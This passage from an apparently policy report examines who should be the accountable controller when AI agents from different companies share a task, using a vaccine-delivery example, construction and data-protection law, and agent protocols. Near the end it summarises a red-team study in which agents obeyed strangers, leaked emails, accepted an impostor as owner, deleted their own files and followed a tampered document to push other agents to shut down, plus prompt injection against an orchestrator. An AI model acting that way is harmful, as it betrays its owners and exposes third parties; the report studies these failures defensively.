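An auction can favour companies that could not pay for a failure. A well-funded carrier that accepted liability for the vaccines would need about $5,000 to cover the check and the remaining risk. A carrier with only $20,000 in assets could lose no more than that. The check would reduce its expected loss by $1,000, which is less than the check costs, so it would skip the check and expect to lose $1,200 per order. It could therefore bid $3,800 less than the well-funded carrier and win. If the vaccines spoiled, the clinic would have to bear the other $180,000.

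Bonds would help if they were large enough. In a sample bid from Tomašev and colleagues, an agent offers to do a job for $5 and posts a 50-cent bond. At that rate, the bond on a $5,000 freight job would be $500, but a carrier would need at least $60,000 at stake before the $3,000 check was worth buying. The clinic would need a $200,000 bond to be fully protected. Few small carriers could set aside that much for each shipment, but they might be able to buy insurance instead.

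The team also proposes using an agent's reputation to decide how much authority it gets. An agent could build a good record by accepting only easy jobs, so the team suggests credentials for specific skills. The clinic would learn more from a history of successful refrigerated deliveries than from a high overall score.

It also proposes making some safety checks compulsory, so that agents cannot win work by skipping them. If every carrier had to confirm the temperature and its unit, the poorly funded carrier would lose part of its price advantage. That carrier still could not pay for a spoiled shipment, so the clinic would also need the bond or insurance.

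### Assignments made faster than people can review them

Agents can offer and accept tasks within seconds. If the freight company receives 600 offers a day that would make it a controller, and each takes two minutes to review, reviewing them all would take 20 hours. A lone employee would soon start approving them without reading them properly. Tomašev and colleagues warn of this effect, called alarm fatigue, and suggest letting routine tasks proceed while requiring a person to step in when the system is uncertain or something unexpected happens.

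Uncertainty would not have triggered a review of the vaccine order, because no agent reported any. The cargo's value and the fact that spoiled vaccines cannot be restored would have been better triggers. If only 15 offers a day involved more than $100,000, an employee could review them all in half an hour.

The company could authorise its agent in advance to accept the other 585. But if each carried a possible loss of $10,000, the company could take on $5.85 million of liability in a day without anyone looking at an offer. The authorisation therefore needs a limit on total liability as well as on each task, especially since the same misread unit could spoil many shipments at once.

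## Combining a default controller with appointment by task

A fixed rule may assign a controller that cannot see the work, and a system of appointments leaves nobody in charge if no company accepts. A combined design tries to avoid both problems by letting the parties appoint a controller for a task, with a rule that assigns a default controller if they don't or if the appointment is a sham. Building sites in Britain use a similar system. They face a similar difficulty, since many firms work on one structure and dangers often arise where one firm's work meets another's.

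### The principal contractor on a building site

Under Britain's *Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015*, the client is whoever is having the work done. If more than one contractor will work on the project, or foreseeably might, the client must make two written appointments before building begins. A principal designer coordinates safety before construction, and a principal contractor coordinates it on site. A business client that fails to make either appointment must carry out the missing party's duties itself.

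If a hotel owner hires a roofer, a scaffolder and an electrician but appoints no principal contractor, the owner must plan, manage and monitor the safety of the site, even if they know nothing about roofing. Few owners would want that job, so this kind of rule, which lawyers call a penalty default, gives them a reason to appoint somebody who can do it.

The rule is different for householders, who would usually manage a site poorly. If a householder appoints nobody, the contractor in control of the construction phase automatically becomes the principal contractor, and the designer in control of the earlier phase becomes the principal designer. A default works only if somebody always fits its description, and a reader commenting on Designing Buildings' *CDM 2015 principal designer duties* asks who becomes the principal designer if a domestic project has no designer.

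Under the regulations, the client still has duties after making an appointment. It must take reasonable steps to check that the appointee has the necessary skills and experience, and later that it is doing the job. A contractor that lacks those skills must refuse the appointment. Everyone with a duty on the project must cooperate with the others as far as the others need to carry out their own duties. If a project has several clients, they can agree in writing to treat one of them as the only client, but the rest must still cooperate and share the relevant information they hold.

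The regulations require the principal designer to have control over the pre-construction phase. The Health and Safety Executive's guide *Are you a principal contractor?* describes the principal contractor as the contractor with control over the construction phase. A client that appointed a powerless firm might therefore have failed to appoint anybody, although the regulations contain no express rule to that effect. The client would probably also have broken its duty to check the firm's abilities.

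### How the construction rules have worked

Under an earlier version of the regulations, clients had to appoint a safety coordinator. Designing Buildings explains that they often contracted the job out to somebody who was rarely part of the project team and had little influence over the design. The 2015 regulations replaced this coordinator with the principal designer, who was meant to have the power to change the plans.

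The change has only partly worked. HSE's *Implementation of the Principal Designer Role within CDM 2015* summarises independent research that found variable compliance, with principal designers carrying out an average of 13 of 20 typical activities on a project. About half of survey respondents thought the role could bring high value to future projects, and another 21% rated its potential value moderate to high. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the research drew on 849 survey responses and 20 organisations. These are the industry's opinions of the role, so they don't measure how many accidents it prevented.

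HSE's second review of the regulations, published in 2026, concluded that they remain "fit for purpose", according to Construction Management's *CDM 2015 ‘remains fit for purpose’, concludes HSE review*. HSE found that the appointed roles had helped coordination and that the remaining gaps did not justify changing the law. But the lawyer Emma Evans points out in *CDM 2015 review* that construction's fatal injury rate is still well above the average for all industries. Without a comparable industry that lacks these rules, it is hard to tell how much they help.

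The review's criticisms are more useful for designing a rule for agents. The compliance consultant Ross Gooding reports that clients often appoint a principal designer just before construction, when it is too late to remove many risks. Some appointees offer a cheap service after a short training course, and projects accumulate generic, copied documents that nobody finds useful. Many clients also believe they can delegate all their responsibility.

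Agents could repeat these mistakes much faster. Appointing a controller for the vaccine order after the freight agent has booked the truck would be as late as appointing a principal designer after the architect has finished the plans. An agent could also produce a flawless appointment letter for every order without giving the appointee any control.

The courts have enforced both the default and the duties that remain after an appointment. Outsource Safety's *Client fails to appoint a Principal Contractor and receives £200,000 fine* describes a client that had taken on the principal contractor's duties by default. In October 2023, a client, principal designer and principal contractor were all convicted after a slate fell from a hotel roof and injured a three-year-old child. The British Safety Council reports that their fines totalled £410,000. The safety company HASpod (2023) counted 174 fines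 under the regulations between August 2015 and November 2023, worth about £16.3 million. More than half of the breaches involved contractors or principal contractors.

HSE can also act when a breach has not caused an injury. Gordons' *Construction client sentenced after the death of a worker on site* (2025) describes a client who received a suspended prison sentence for putting workers at risk of falls. Police had found a worker dead on the site, apparently from natural causes, and HSE's inspectors then discovered the unrelated dangers. They could see unprotected holes in the floor, but an inspector would need access to four companies' software to find out whether a controller really had power over their agents.

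### Looking past the contract

Data protection law deals more directly with misleading appointments. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart, the data controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A company that handles data only on the data controller's instructions is a processor, which has fewer duties. This gives companies a reason to call themselves processors, but a processor that starts deciding for itself why and how to process the data becomes a data controller for that processing.

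The payment-messaging network SWIFT called itself a data processor for the banks that used it. In 2006, after news emerged that it had given the US Treasury access to payment data, European data protection authorities concluded that it was a controller because it had made decisions about the data that went beyond the banks' instructions.

Suppose the clinic's purchasing agent sends the wholesaler a list of patients' appointments to show when the clinic needs the vaccines. If the wholesaler's agent uses the list only to schedule the clinic's delivery, the wholesaler is probably a processor. If the agent also uses it to forecast demand for the wholesaler's own business, the wholesaler is a data controller for that use, regardless of its contract with the clinic.

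Companies that jointly decide the purposes and means of processing personal data are joint data controllers. They must agree who will carry out each duty, such as answering requests for copies of the data, and tell the people affected the main points of the agreement. But those people can exercise their rights against any of the companies. If unlawful processing causes damage, each company responsible for it can be liable for the full amount. A company that pays the full amount can then recover the others' shares from them.

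Joint data controllers are not always equally responsible. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a clothing retailer with Facebook's "Like" button on its website was a joint controller for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. Dividing the vaccine order into similar stages would be fairer than making every company responsible for everything.

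These rules protect the affected person well, but they do not put any joint data controller in charge of the others. They can also leave companies unsure of their legal position for years. In 2011, a German regulator ordered the operator of a Facebook page to deactivate it, but the Court of Justice did not decide until 2018 that such an operator was jointly responsible with Facebook. A company running agents needs to know who is in charge before the work starts.

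In January 2026, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applied existing law to agents in *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its report on agentic AI. The chapter rejects the idea that agents should count as legal entities. Organisations remain responsible for how they use personal data, even if they cannot fully control an agent, because they still choose whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept. Suppliers should make sure their systems suit the customer and the task.

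The ICO was less specific about systems from several suppliers. It warned that data may pass between agents from different organisations, whose varying approaches to security and transparency could significantly increase the risk of breaches. It said that identifying "one or more data controllers" was essential for effective controls, but did not explain how suppliers should divide their duties or when they would be joint data controllers. The ICO planned to set out its expectations for agents in a code of practice on AI and automated decision-making.

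### What the parties should agree

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives more practical advice on dividing responsibilities in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. Version 1.5, published in May, starts from the principle that these organisations and the people in them remain accountable for what the agents do.

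IMDA suggests that an organisation's leaders decide what agents may be used for and what data they can access. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents, while cybersecurity teams set basic protections and look for weaknesses. Users follow the organisation's policies and report problems. In one case study, the accounting firm PwC Singapore uses three agents to draft parts of internal reports. A risk team advises on controls, a technical team maintains the system, and specialists check the drafts. A "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use and must ensure that people oversee the system properly. This role is similar to a controller's, but within a single firm.

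For outside suppliers, IMDA recommends contracts that clarify who is responsible for matters such as security, performance and data protection. If a contract leaves gaps, the deployer should reconsider whether it can accept the risk. It should also ask the supplier to disclose what its agent can do and how it handles data, and to provide technical features such as limited access keys and records of the agent's actions. If the supplier cannot do this, the deployer can look for an alternative, build its own agent or give the supplier's agent less to do.

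The clinic could follow this advice with developer A, but it may not know that the freight company exists until the purchasing agent finds it. Singapore's framework would make each of the four deployers accountable for its own agent, but it does not make one organisation accountable for all four agents.

A membership agreement could bind all four companies before their agents met. Reid and colleagues suggest that it should define important terms, set standards of conduct and require the members to test their agents together. For the vaccine order, it could require a unit for every temperature. The members should also agree how they will respond to incidents and settle disputes. Otherwise, each company could insist that its own agent had acted correctly, and nobody would have the authority to decide between them.

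Shared software can enforce some of these terms. Reid and colleagues propose that both agents restate a deal before committing to it, and that a waiting period follow in which people can intervene. If the wholesaler's agent had restated the limit as 46°F and the freight agent as 46°C, the software could have stopped the booking.

In an example from the same report, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. An agent could similarly keep giving orders on behalf of a controller whose appointment had ended. It should check the appointment again before each important commitment.

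Reid and colleagues leave the members to decide who should bear liability, so the members' agreement could also set out how to choose a controller.

### A rule for the vaccine order

A combined rule for tasks like the clinic's could read as follows:

- A business that starts a task is its controller if agents from two or more organisations will work on it, or foreseeably might. If a consumer starts the task, the orchestrator's developer is the controller.
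- The controller may appoint another organisation. Somebody with authority there must accept in writing before any agent takes an irreversible step. The acceptance must state the tasks it covers and the maximum loss.
- The appointee must be able to see the instructions that pass between the agents, stop the work and pay the stated loss. Otherwise, the appointment is invalid and the previous controller keeps the role.
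- An organisation that in fact directs the other agents shares the controller's liability, whatever its contract says.
- The business that makes an appointment must check the appointee's abilities and act if it learns of a problem.
- An appointee that wants to leave must brief its successor and remains the controller until the successor accepts. If the appointee goes out of business, the role returns to the original controller.

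If nobody appointed a controller for the vaccine order, the clinic would be the controller by default. It would be a poor one, since it cannot see how the freight agent interprets the temperature. But it would know before the order began that it would have to answer to any patient harmed by a spoiled vaccine, so, like the hotel owner, it would have a reason to find a better controller.

The freight company could accept the role in return for a higher price, as in the liability firebreak described earlier. Its agent's promise there could count as acceptance if a person at the company had authorised it. The wholesaler would also have to let the freight company see its shipment records, or the appointment would be invalid.

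Suppose the clinic instead pays $500 for a coordination firm to act as controller, and the firm has $20,000 in assets and no access to the agents. If this appointment were valid, an injured patient might recover only $20,000. The combined rule makes the appointment invalid, so the clinic is still the controller.

A powerful company could also push responsibility onto a weaker one. For example, a platform's terms of service might name every customer as the controller, even though the platform chooses the carriers and customers can't change them. The combined rule would make the platform share the liability because it directs the other agents. The customer would also remain liable, which protects victims but may seem harsh when the customer is a small clinic. The law could let the clinic recover the damages it pays from the platform.

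After an accident, the parties may disagree about whether an appointee had control. A test before the work begins could prevent some of these disputes. The appointee would send each agent a harmless message, read the reply, and pause and restart the agent. If the appointee could do this with all four agents, a court would presume that it had enough control unless somebody proved otherwise. Software could run the test in seconds, although passing it would not prove that the appointee understood the work.

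The parties could sign one appointment for a class of tasks, such as all refrigerated deliveries worth up to $200,000 in a given month, with a limit on the total loss. A separate written appointment for every small purchase would create the kind of paperwork that builders complain about.

### Comparing the three designs

The table compares the combined rule with a fixed assignment and a task assignment.

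| | Fixed assignment | Task assignment | Combined assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | High if only one party fits the definition | High after an acceptance, low before it | High at the start, lower if somebody disputes an appointment |
| Fit with real control | Poor when tasks vary | Good if the parties choose by ability | Good after a sound appointment, sometimes poor by default |
| Room for evasion | Companies can arrange their work to avoid the definition | Companies can appoint a firm with no money | Less, if courts can recognise shams |
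| Behaviour at handover | The controller stays the same even if control moves | Nobody may hold the role during a gap | The old controller stays until a new one accepts |

A fixed assignment works best when tasks are alike and one party nearly always controls them. The operator of a nuclear plant is easy to identify, but the EU AI Act's definition of a provider fits four different companies in the vaccine order. Appointing a controller for each task lets the parties choose the company best placed to run a particular order. But they may be tempted to choose whoever charges the least to accept the liability, and a patient who was not part of the agreement cannot object.

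The combined design takes more work to run because somebody has to judge whether appointments are genuine. It also depends on choosing a sensible default controller. If the default controller can never see enough to do the job and nobody else will take it, the rule gives the victim somebody to sue but does little to prevent the harm.

These drawbacks seem acceptable for orders like the clinic's, where the loss is large and the business that starts the task is easy to identify. The construction regulations are the best evidence that such a design can work, but building projects last for months and their contractors are all in one place. Nobody appears to have compared the three designs using agents from different companies.

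The advantage of the combined rule is clearest in handovers. When the purchasing agent went offline in the earlier example, the wholesaler agreed to take over as controller. If it had refused, the combined rule would have kept the clinic in the role. A departing controller should hand over its records, just as the building-site regulations require a principal designer who leaves early to pass the project's safety file to the principal contractor.

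### When the agents share no rules

All three designs are harder to use in an open environment, where no common authority governs the agents. A fixed assignment needs a government that can enforce it against the controller. A task assignment needs proof that a real company has accepted the role. The combined design needs both, but part of it could still work if the law could be enforced against the business that started the task.

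The construction regulations take a similar approach to foreign designers. If a designer abroad prepares plans for a British project, the party that commissioned the plans must make sure they meet the regulations. If that party is abroad too, the duty passes to the client, unless the client is a householder. A law on agents could likewise make the clinic answerable for work its purchasing agent gave to unknown agents abroad. The patient would have someone to sue, but the clinic might have no way to direct those agents or recover its money from their owners.

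Sometimes even the party that started the work is unknown. Reid and colleagues cite an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in which researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. Agents that run for months may also form arrangements that no single business started.

Decentralised governance is a partial solution. Reid and colleagues use the term polycentric governance for a system in which several independent authorities operate in the same area. An agent joins voluntarily by adopting shared standards, then looks for other agents that follow them and verifies that they do. For the vaccine order, a carriers' association could vouch for the freight agent, a medicines regulator for the wholesaler's agent and a card network for the payment agent. None of these bodies would govern the whole order, but the clinic would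 know which companies it was dealing with.

Payment companies have already built some of this. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026, allowing some bank customers to authorise an agent to buy things for them. The shop, its bank and the customer's bank can see that an agent made the purchase. General-purpose systems for identifying agents are less developed. Reid and colleagues report that the technical standards are mature, but that no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials. They compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically.

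Withdrawing a credential is also difficult without a central body to notify everyone. Current systems make credentials expire quickly, which does not suit long-running agents. An agent can also inflate its reputation score by registering many identities and using them to praise itself. Linking every identity to a verified principal would help, but only among agents whose owners agreed to take part.

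Members of a decentralised system could include a default controller in their standards. For example, any business whose agent carried the shared credential could promise to act as controller of the tasks that agent started, unless another member accepted the role. Members could refuse to deal with a business that broke this promise. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found that communities can protect shared resources such as fisheries without a central authority if their members monitor one another and punish violations in proportion to their seriousness. Such enforcement would be much harder in a system of AI agents if an expelled business could return under a new name.

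Nobody could force other agents to join, and no member would have the authority to stop a failure that spread across several platforms. A deployer therefore still needs limits on what its agent may do with agents that have not joined. The clinic could let its agent buy up to $200 of printer paper from an unknown seller, but let it order vaccines only from companies that have accepted the shared rules.

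## Giving the controller power over other developers' agents

Suppose all four companies in the vaccine order have accepted shared rules, and the clinic is the controller. The clinic tells the freight agent to use a refrigerated truck. Developer C built that agent and the freight company runs it, so the clinic cannot change its software. The instruction is effective only if the agent can verify that the clinic sent it, if the clinic has authority over that part of the booking, and if the work stops when the clinic refuses or withdraws permission. Appointing the clinic as controller doesn't meet these conditions by itself, because the freight agent acts on messages and credentials, and the appointment binds only the companies.

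### Verifying the sender

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that training agents to behave well is not enough, and they propose shared systems to supplement it. One is identity binding, which authenticates a person or company and links that identity to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. The name need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it after an accident, as internet providers sometimes identify customers in criminal investigations.

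The link has to reach the particular copy of the agent doing the work. The freight company may run hundreds of copies at once, each with its own customer, history and tools, and permission for one should not extend to the rest. Chan and colleagues propose giving each copy an ID that can carry certificates, such as one listing the tools that copy can use. These IDs are only useful if other companies recognise them, whereas tools for overseeing an agent or undoing its actions help even a company that adopts them alone.

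A valid ID also doesn't prove that the agent still runs the same software. A dishonest owner could register a good model, build a reputation and then switch to a different model. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes tying the ID to a code computed from the model, which changes if the model does, and comparing the agent's behaviour with a recorded profile. But an honest update would also change the code, so the controller would still have to decide whether to trust the new version.

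A2A offers a simpler method, in which an agent can sign the card that describes it. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), the signature lets others confirm that the card came from the internet domain it names. AGNTCY, an open-source project, is building its own identity system for agents and so has an interest in pointing out what A2A lacks. It acknowledges that proving who published an agent's credentials does not settle whether to trust the issuer. The clinic could confirm that it was dealing with the freight company's agent without learning anything about how the company handles vaccines.

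### A delegation that narrows at each step

Once the agents can identify each other, the clinic's manager can sign a delegation, a digital record of what an agent may do on the clinic's behalf. The signature makes any later change to the record detectable. The table shows how the permissions might shrink as the order passes down the chain.

| Delegation | Permission | Spending limit | Expires | Further delegations allowed |
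|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager to purchasing agent | Buy the vaccines and arrange delivery at 2–8°C | $206,000 | 18:00 | 2 |
| Purchasing agent to freight agent | Arrange delivery at 2–8°C | $6,000 | 15:00 | 1 |
| Freight agent to truck depot's agent | Reserve one refrigerated truck | $4,000 | 12:00 | 0 |

The freight agent could not let the depot's agent spend $7,000 or work until 16:00, because the freight agent doesn't have those permissions itself. The limits would also have exposed the original mistake, because software comparing "46" with a range of 2–8°C could not confirm that the number fell inside it and should have rejected the request.

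Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, describe a way to check such chains whenever an agent tries to do something. Their model, published in June, starts with the people who may already use a resource, such as a folder of documents. Let H be those people, D the agents that a chain of valid delegations connects to someone in H, and S the agents with an active session in the right part of the organisation. The model then allows access to

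H ∪ (S ∩ D),

which means the original people plus any agent that is in both S and D. An agent loses access if its session ends or if any delegation it depends on lapses, unless another valid chain supports it.

Ibrahim and Li prove that, if the existing rules meet certain conditions, every agent that passes this check has a permitted person, a valid chain and an active session behind it. They also timed the check on simulated versions of Google Drive and Slack. With nearly 800,000 recorded relationships, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle, although the average check took about twice as long as it did without the agents.

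A harder problem is that the clinic's manager can spend the clinic's money but has no rights over the freight company's trucks. In this model, a chain that starts with the manager alone could not authorise an agent to use them, even if everyone signed it correctly. The freight company must separately grant the clinic the right to set the conditions for this shipment. A controller's power over another company's agent depends on that company's consent, which a membership agreement could require in advance.

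The model would also need additions for the vaccine order. Ibrahim and Li define a depth limit, K, on how many times agents can pass authority on, where K = 0 forbids further delegation. They also define group delegation, which takes effect only if a set number of principals approve, such as two out of three. They leave both out of the core model but outline how to add them. A small depth limit needs a separate relation for each permitted step. For group delegation, a trusted system could confirm the group's approval before recording the delegation.

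Requiring two out of three approvals would suit an irreversible step such as loading the vaccines. The clinic, the wholesaler and the freight company could each have a vote, so that no company could release the cargo alone. But this rule would have protected the vaccines only if at least two of the three had checked the temperature. If they had all looked at the same unlabelled number, a second approval would have added little protection.

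Ibrahim and Li also assume that all the agents can reach one central authorisation service and that every action passes through a checkpoint. A single company can arrange this, but four companies would have to agree on who runs the service and define which permissions are narrower than others. Software can easily compare $4,000 with $6,000, but it can't tell whether "insulated van" falls within "refrigerated transport" unless someone has specified whether it does.

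### Withdrawal and the stop command

Suppose the clinic withdraws the freight agent's permission at 10:05, but the signed record says it lasts until 15:00. A warehouse that checks only the signature and expiry time will keep accepting the agent's instructions for almost five hours. A warehouse that checks a live record, as Ibrahim and Li propose, will refuse the next instruction. Permissions that last ten minutes and renew automatically would be a compromise, because a withdrawn permission would expire within ten minutes. But if the renewal service failed, legitimate work would stop too.

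Withdrawing a permission limits what an agent can do next, but the controller may also want the agent to stop work in progress. A2A has a command for this, called CancelTask. In Google's service, the caller needs an authorised credential to use it, according to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*. The receiving agent must also support cancellation. A demonstration agent in *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, responds to every cancellation request with the error "cancel not supported". This is only sample code, but a company could easily copy it into a real product without adding a way to stop the work.

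The controller may be unable to see the task it wants to cancel. AGNTCY explains that A2A requires each agent to check whether a caller may view or cancel a task, but lets the agent's operator decide who qualifies. If the purchasing agent opened the task and the wholesaler later became the controller, the freight agent might refuse the wholesaler's command to cancel it. The companies should agree on the controller's access before the work begins and test the cancel command on every agent.

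If an agent ignores the command, the controller needs help from the systems the agent depends on. The warehouse can refuse to release the vaccines, and the payment company can hold the money. Chan and colleagues also propose rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's actions. A rollback could cancel a booking or correct a record, but it could not restore vaccines that have become too warm.

### What the protocols carry

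Companies could build all of this themselves, but it would be much easier if the common protocols supported it. According to AGNTCY, version 1.0.1 of A2A, released in May 2026, lets an agent that lacks permission for a step pause its task and ask for authorisation. If it is working for another agent, that agent can pause too, and the request can pass up the chain until it reaches a person.

The A2A protocol does not define what an approval means. If the freight agent asks whether it may use an uncooled truck on a cold day and the clinic agrees, A2A does not specify how long the approval lasts or how to withdraw it. It does forbid agents from assuming that an approval covers later messages in the same task, unless the agent's operator, the credential's issuer or an added extension provides for that. AGNTCY proposes an approval record that would name the task, the permitted action and the expiry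 time, but the record does not exist yet.

An A2A request also has no standard field for the operation the sender wants. The freight agent has to work that out from the content of the message, so a rule such as "ask before booking an uncooled truck" can't be checked against a fixed field. Such rules are easier to enforce in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, because each request names the tool. AGNTCY suggests that A2A senders declare the operation in advance, provided that a declaration can only narrow what they may do. Otherwise, an agent could gain a power by declaring it.

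MCP builds on OAuth, the system that lets one app use another without the user's password. The July 2026 revision recommends that an agent's software identify itself with a web address its owner controls, so a company doesn't have to register every agent with every partner in advance. This helps parties with no prior relationship connect, but it doesn't carry a record of who delegated what to whom.

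The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) comes closest to recording a person's consent. In the design Google announced in September 2025, a buyer signs a digital "mandate" that sets the conditions for a purchase or approves a particular basket of goods. The payment company in the vaccine order could use a mandate to confirm that the clinic had agreed to pay the wholesaler $200,000. The mandate would also be useful evidence in a payment dispute, but it would not show who was responsible for keeping the vaccines cold.

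| Protocol | Evidence of authority | Main gap for a controller |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | Signed agent cards, access checks and requests for approval | No standard scope, duration or withdrawal for an approval |
| MCP | Credentials for using a named tool | No record of the delegation chain behind the request |
| AP2 | The buyer's signed consent to a purchase | Covers the payment, not the rest of the task |

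None of the three has a standard field for the organisation that is accountable for the joint result. But A2A allows extensions, so the four companies could add one containing the controller's name, the task number and a link to the signed acceptance. An agent that didn't support the extension might ignore it, so the companies would have to make support a condition of membership.

Official standards are at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and *Agents of Chaos* notes that its priorities include identity, authorisation and security. NIST's cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on agent identity that month and took comments until April, but the paper proposes work and imposes no requirements. The July draft on authorisation for AI agents from the IETF (2026), which develops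 internet standards, is also a working document. Even a finished identity standard would only help an agent recognise the controller. The companies or the law would still have to give the controller its powers.

### Whose instructions an agent follows

An agent must still weigh a verified instruction against its other instructions. Model developers train their models to rank instructions by source. OpenAI's Model Spec puts the company's own rules first, then instructions from the business that builds a product on the model, then instructions from the user. Instructions found in documents or text from tools have no authority by default, so the model should treat them as information unless someone with authority has told it to follow them.

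Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly ranks Anthropic first, then the "operator" that deploys the model, then the user. Another AI agent can be an operator or user. If it is neither, Claude should treat its instructions as information.

In the vaccine order, the freight company is the operator of its agent. Suppose the company has told the agent never to keep a truck waiting for more than 30 minutes, and the clinic orders the agent to wait for an inspector who is an hour away. A2A labels messages from the requesting side as "user", but the freight company's software controls how they are presented to the model. If the software presents the clinic's order as a user message, the freight company's rule outranks it. If the software presents the order as outside data, the order has no authority.

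The freight company can resolve this by instructing the agent to put the controller's signed conditions ahead of price and schedule for this task. The ranking would then favour the controller. The model developer's rules would still rank highest, which is a useful limit because a controller should not be able to make another company's agent forge a temperature log.

Under Anthropic's constitution, if an agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved, rather than as the approval itself. The purchasing agent's message that "the manager has agreed to an uncooled truck" would therefore not be enough to book one. Ordinary software could check the manager's signature before the booking goes through, so that the decision would not depend on the model's judgement of a persuasive message.

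A model provider can also interrupt a task without explanation. In one case from *Agents of Chaos*, an agent running on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, tried to summarise news about the imprisonment of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. The response stopped partway with the message "An unknown error occurred". A controller that receives such a message can't tell whether to try again, rephrase the request or find another agent. The members' rules could require agents to identify refusals explicitly, although the company running the agent may not know the cause either.

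### How agents treated people who were not their owners

Developers set rules for how their models should rank instructions, and *Agents of Chaos* shows how badly this ranking can fail in practice. Twenty researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to break six agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. The agents had email accounts, chat channels and broad access to their own computers. Each had an owner, but other people could message it too.

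The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, as long as the requests did not look harmful. Strangers got them to list and move files, run commands and search the internet. One researcher invented an urgent deadline and got an agent to send a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that were unrelated to that researcher. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number found in an email but then sent the entire email with the number still in it.

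A researcher tried to impersonate an agent's owner by changing their display name to the owner's. In an existing chat, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID was still the researcher's and refused to cooperate. But when the researcher opened a new private chat under the same false name, the agent accepted them as its owner, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and handed over administrative access. A freight agent that recognised its controller by name would be open to the same trick.

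In a longer-lasting, indirect attack, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and to save a link to it in the agent's memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added invented holidays with special rules. On one of these holidays, the agent tried to get other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server after their names appeared on a list of banned members, and it shared the link with another agent unprompted. Checking who sent a message would not have stopped this, because the instructions came from a document that the agent already trusted. A controller's standing instructions therefore need a signature and a version number, so that nobody can change them unnoticed.

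The agents resisted some attacks. One refused to alter stored emails, although it was technically able to, and another dismissed more than 14 attempts to override its rules with fake administrator commands. Two agents rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. But they checked the claim by asking the chat account that the email had described as stolen. They rejected every other proof of identity that the researcher offered, so a real owner who had lost the account could not have regained control. A controller needs a recovery method that does not rely on the channel it may have lost.

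The study was designed to find weaknesses, so it can't show how often they occur. The agents also had unusually few restrictions, and newer models may do better. Still, the cases suggest that a controller shouldn't rely on an agent to work out from a conversation who is in charge.

### Whether the controller can review enough

Even if the clinic has all the credentials it needs and every agent obeys, it still has to know what to tell them. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) examine software companies in which AI agents write code, automated tests check it, and a person approves each change. They use the term "responsibility vacuum" for a decision that goes ahead even though nobody has both the authority to make it and the capacity to work out, in the time available, what it will do and how it might fail.

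Let G be the number of decisions per hour that need approval and H the number one reviewer can properly understand. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, H is 5. If the agents produce 30 decisions an hour, G is 30 and the reviewer has two minutes for each. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that once G exceeds H by some factor τ, review becomes a ritual in which the reviewer approves whatever has passed the automated tests, rather than just getting a little worse. They provide no measurements to support this argument and do not estimate τ, which would vary with the work.

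They also argue that adding automated checks makes the problem worse, because busy reviewers look at the test results instead of the work itself. In the vaccine order, for example, an approval screen might have shown green ticks for the address, the price and the temperature limit, since an ordinary truck does stay below 46°C. More ticks would not have prompted anyone to ask about the temperature unit.

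This part of Romanchuk and Bondar's argument goes too far if the aim is to prevent harm. A check that rejects any temperature without a unit saves the vaccines even if the reviewer never understands why. They are concerned with whether anybody understood the decision, which matters for blame but is separate from how many shipments spoil. Automated checks work well for known faults, and people are still needed for faults that no check covers.

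If the clinic had to approve every step based on those green ticks, it would be in the "moral crumple zone" described earlier, taking the blame for failures it had no real chance to prevent. The records might not reveal this. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* points out that a log can show that a person intervened in a decision but not whether they exercised real judgement.

Romanchuk and Bondar see three options for a company when people can't keep up with its agents. It can slow the agents down until people can keep up, make somebody responsible for a whole batch or system instead of each decision, or let the system act alone and treat the results as the organisation's liability. The second option is closest to what a controller does. The controller would set the rules, decide which steps need a person and answer for the overall results.

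Sampling could make that manageable. Suppose a controller oversees 2,000 orders a month and fully reviews 100 chosen at random. If 2% of orders contain the same fault, the sample has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. The controller could then add a check for that fault. But around 38 of the 40 faulty orders would have gone out without a full review. Expensive or irreversible steps therefore need a review before they happen, and the controller needs the power to make the agents wait for it.

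### One compromised orchestrator

Giving one party this much power creates a new danger. An attacker who takes over the controller's orchestrator may send the other agents harmful instructions with valid credentials. The attacker might steal a key or hide instructions in a document that the orchestrator reads, a technique called prompt injection. The more reliably the agents obey their controller, the more damage this could do.

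Narrow permissions limit the harm a fooled agent can do. In an example from Ibrahim and Li, a programmer delegates a job to a planning agent, which lets one agent read documents and another change the code. A malicious document contains instructions for the reading agent to deploy the code. Even if the reading agent is fooled, the attempt fails because it has no permission to touch the code.

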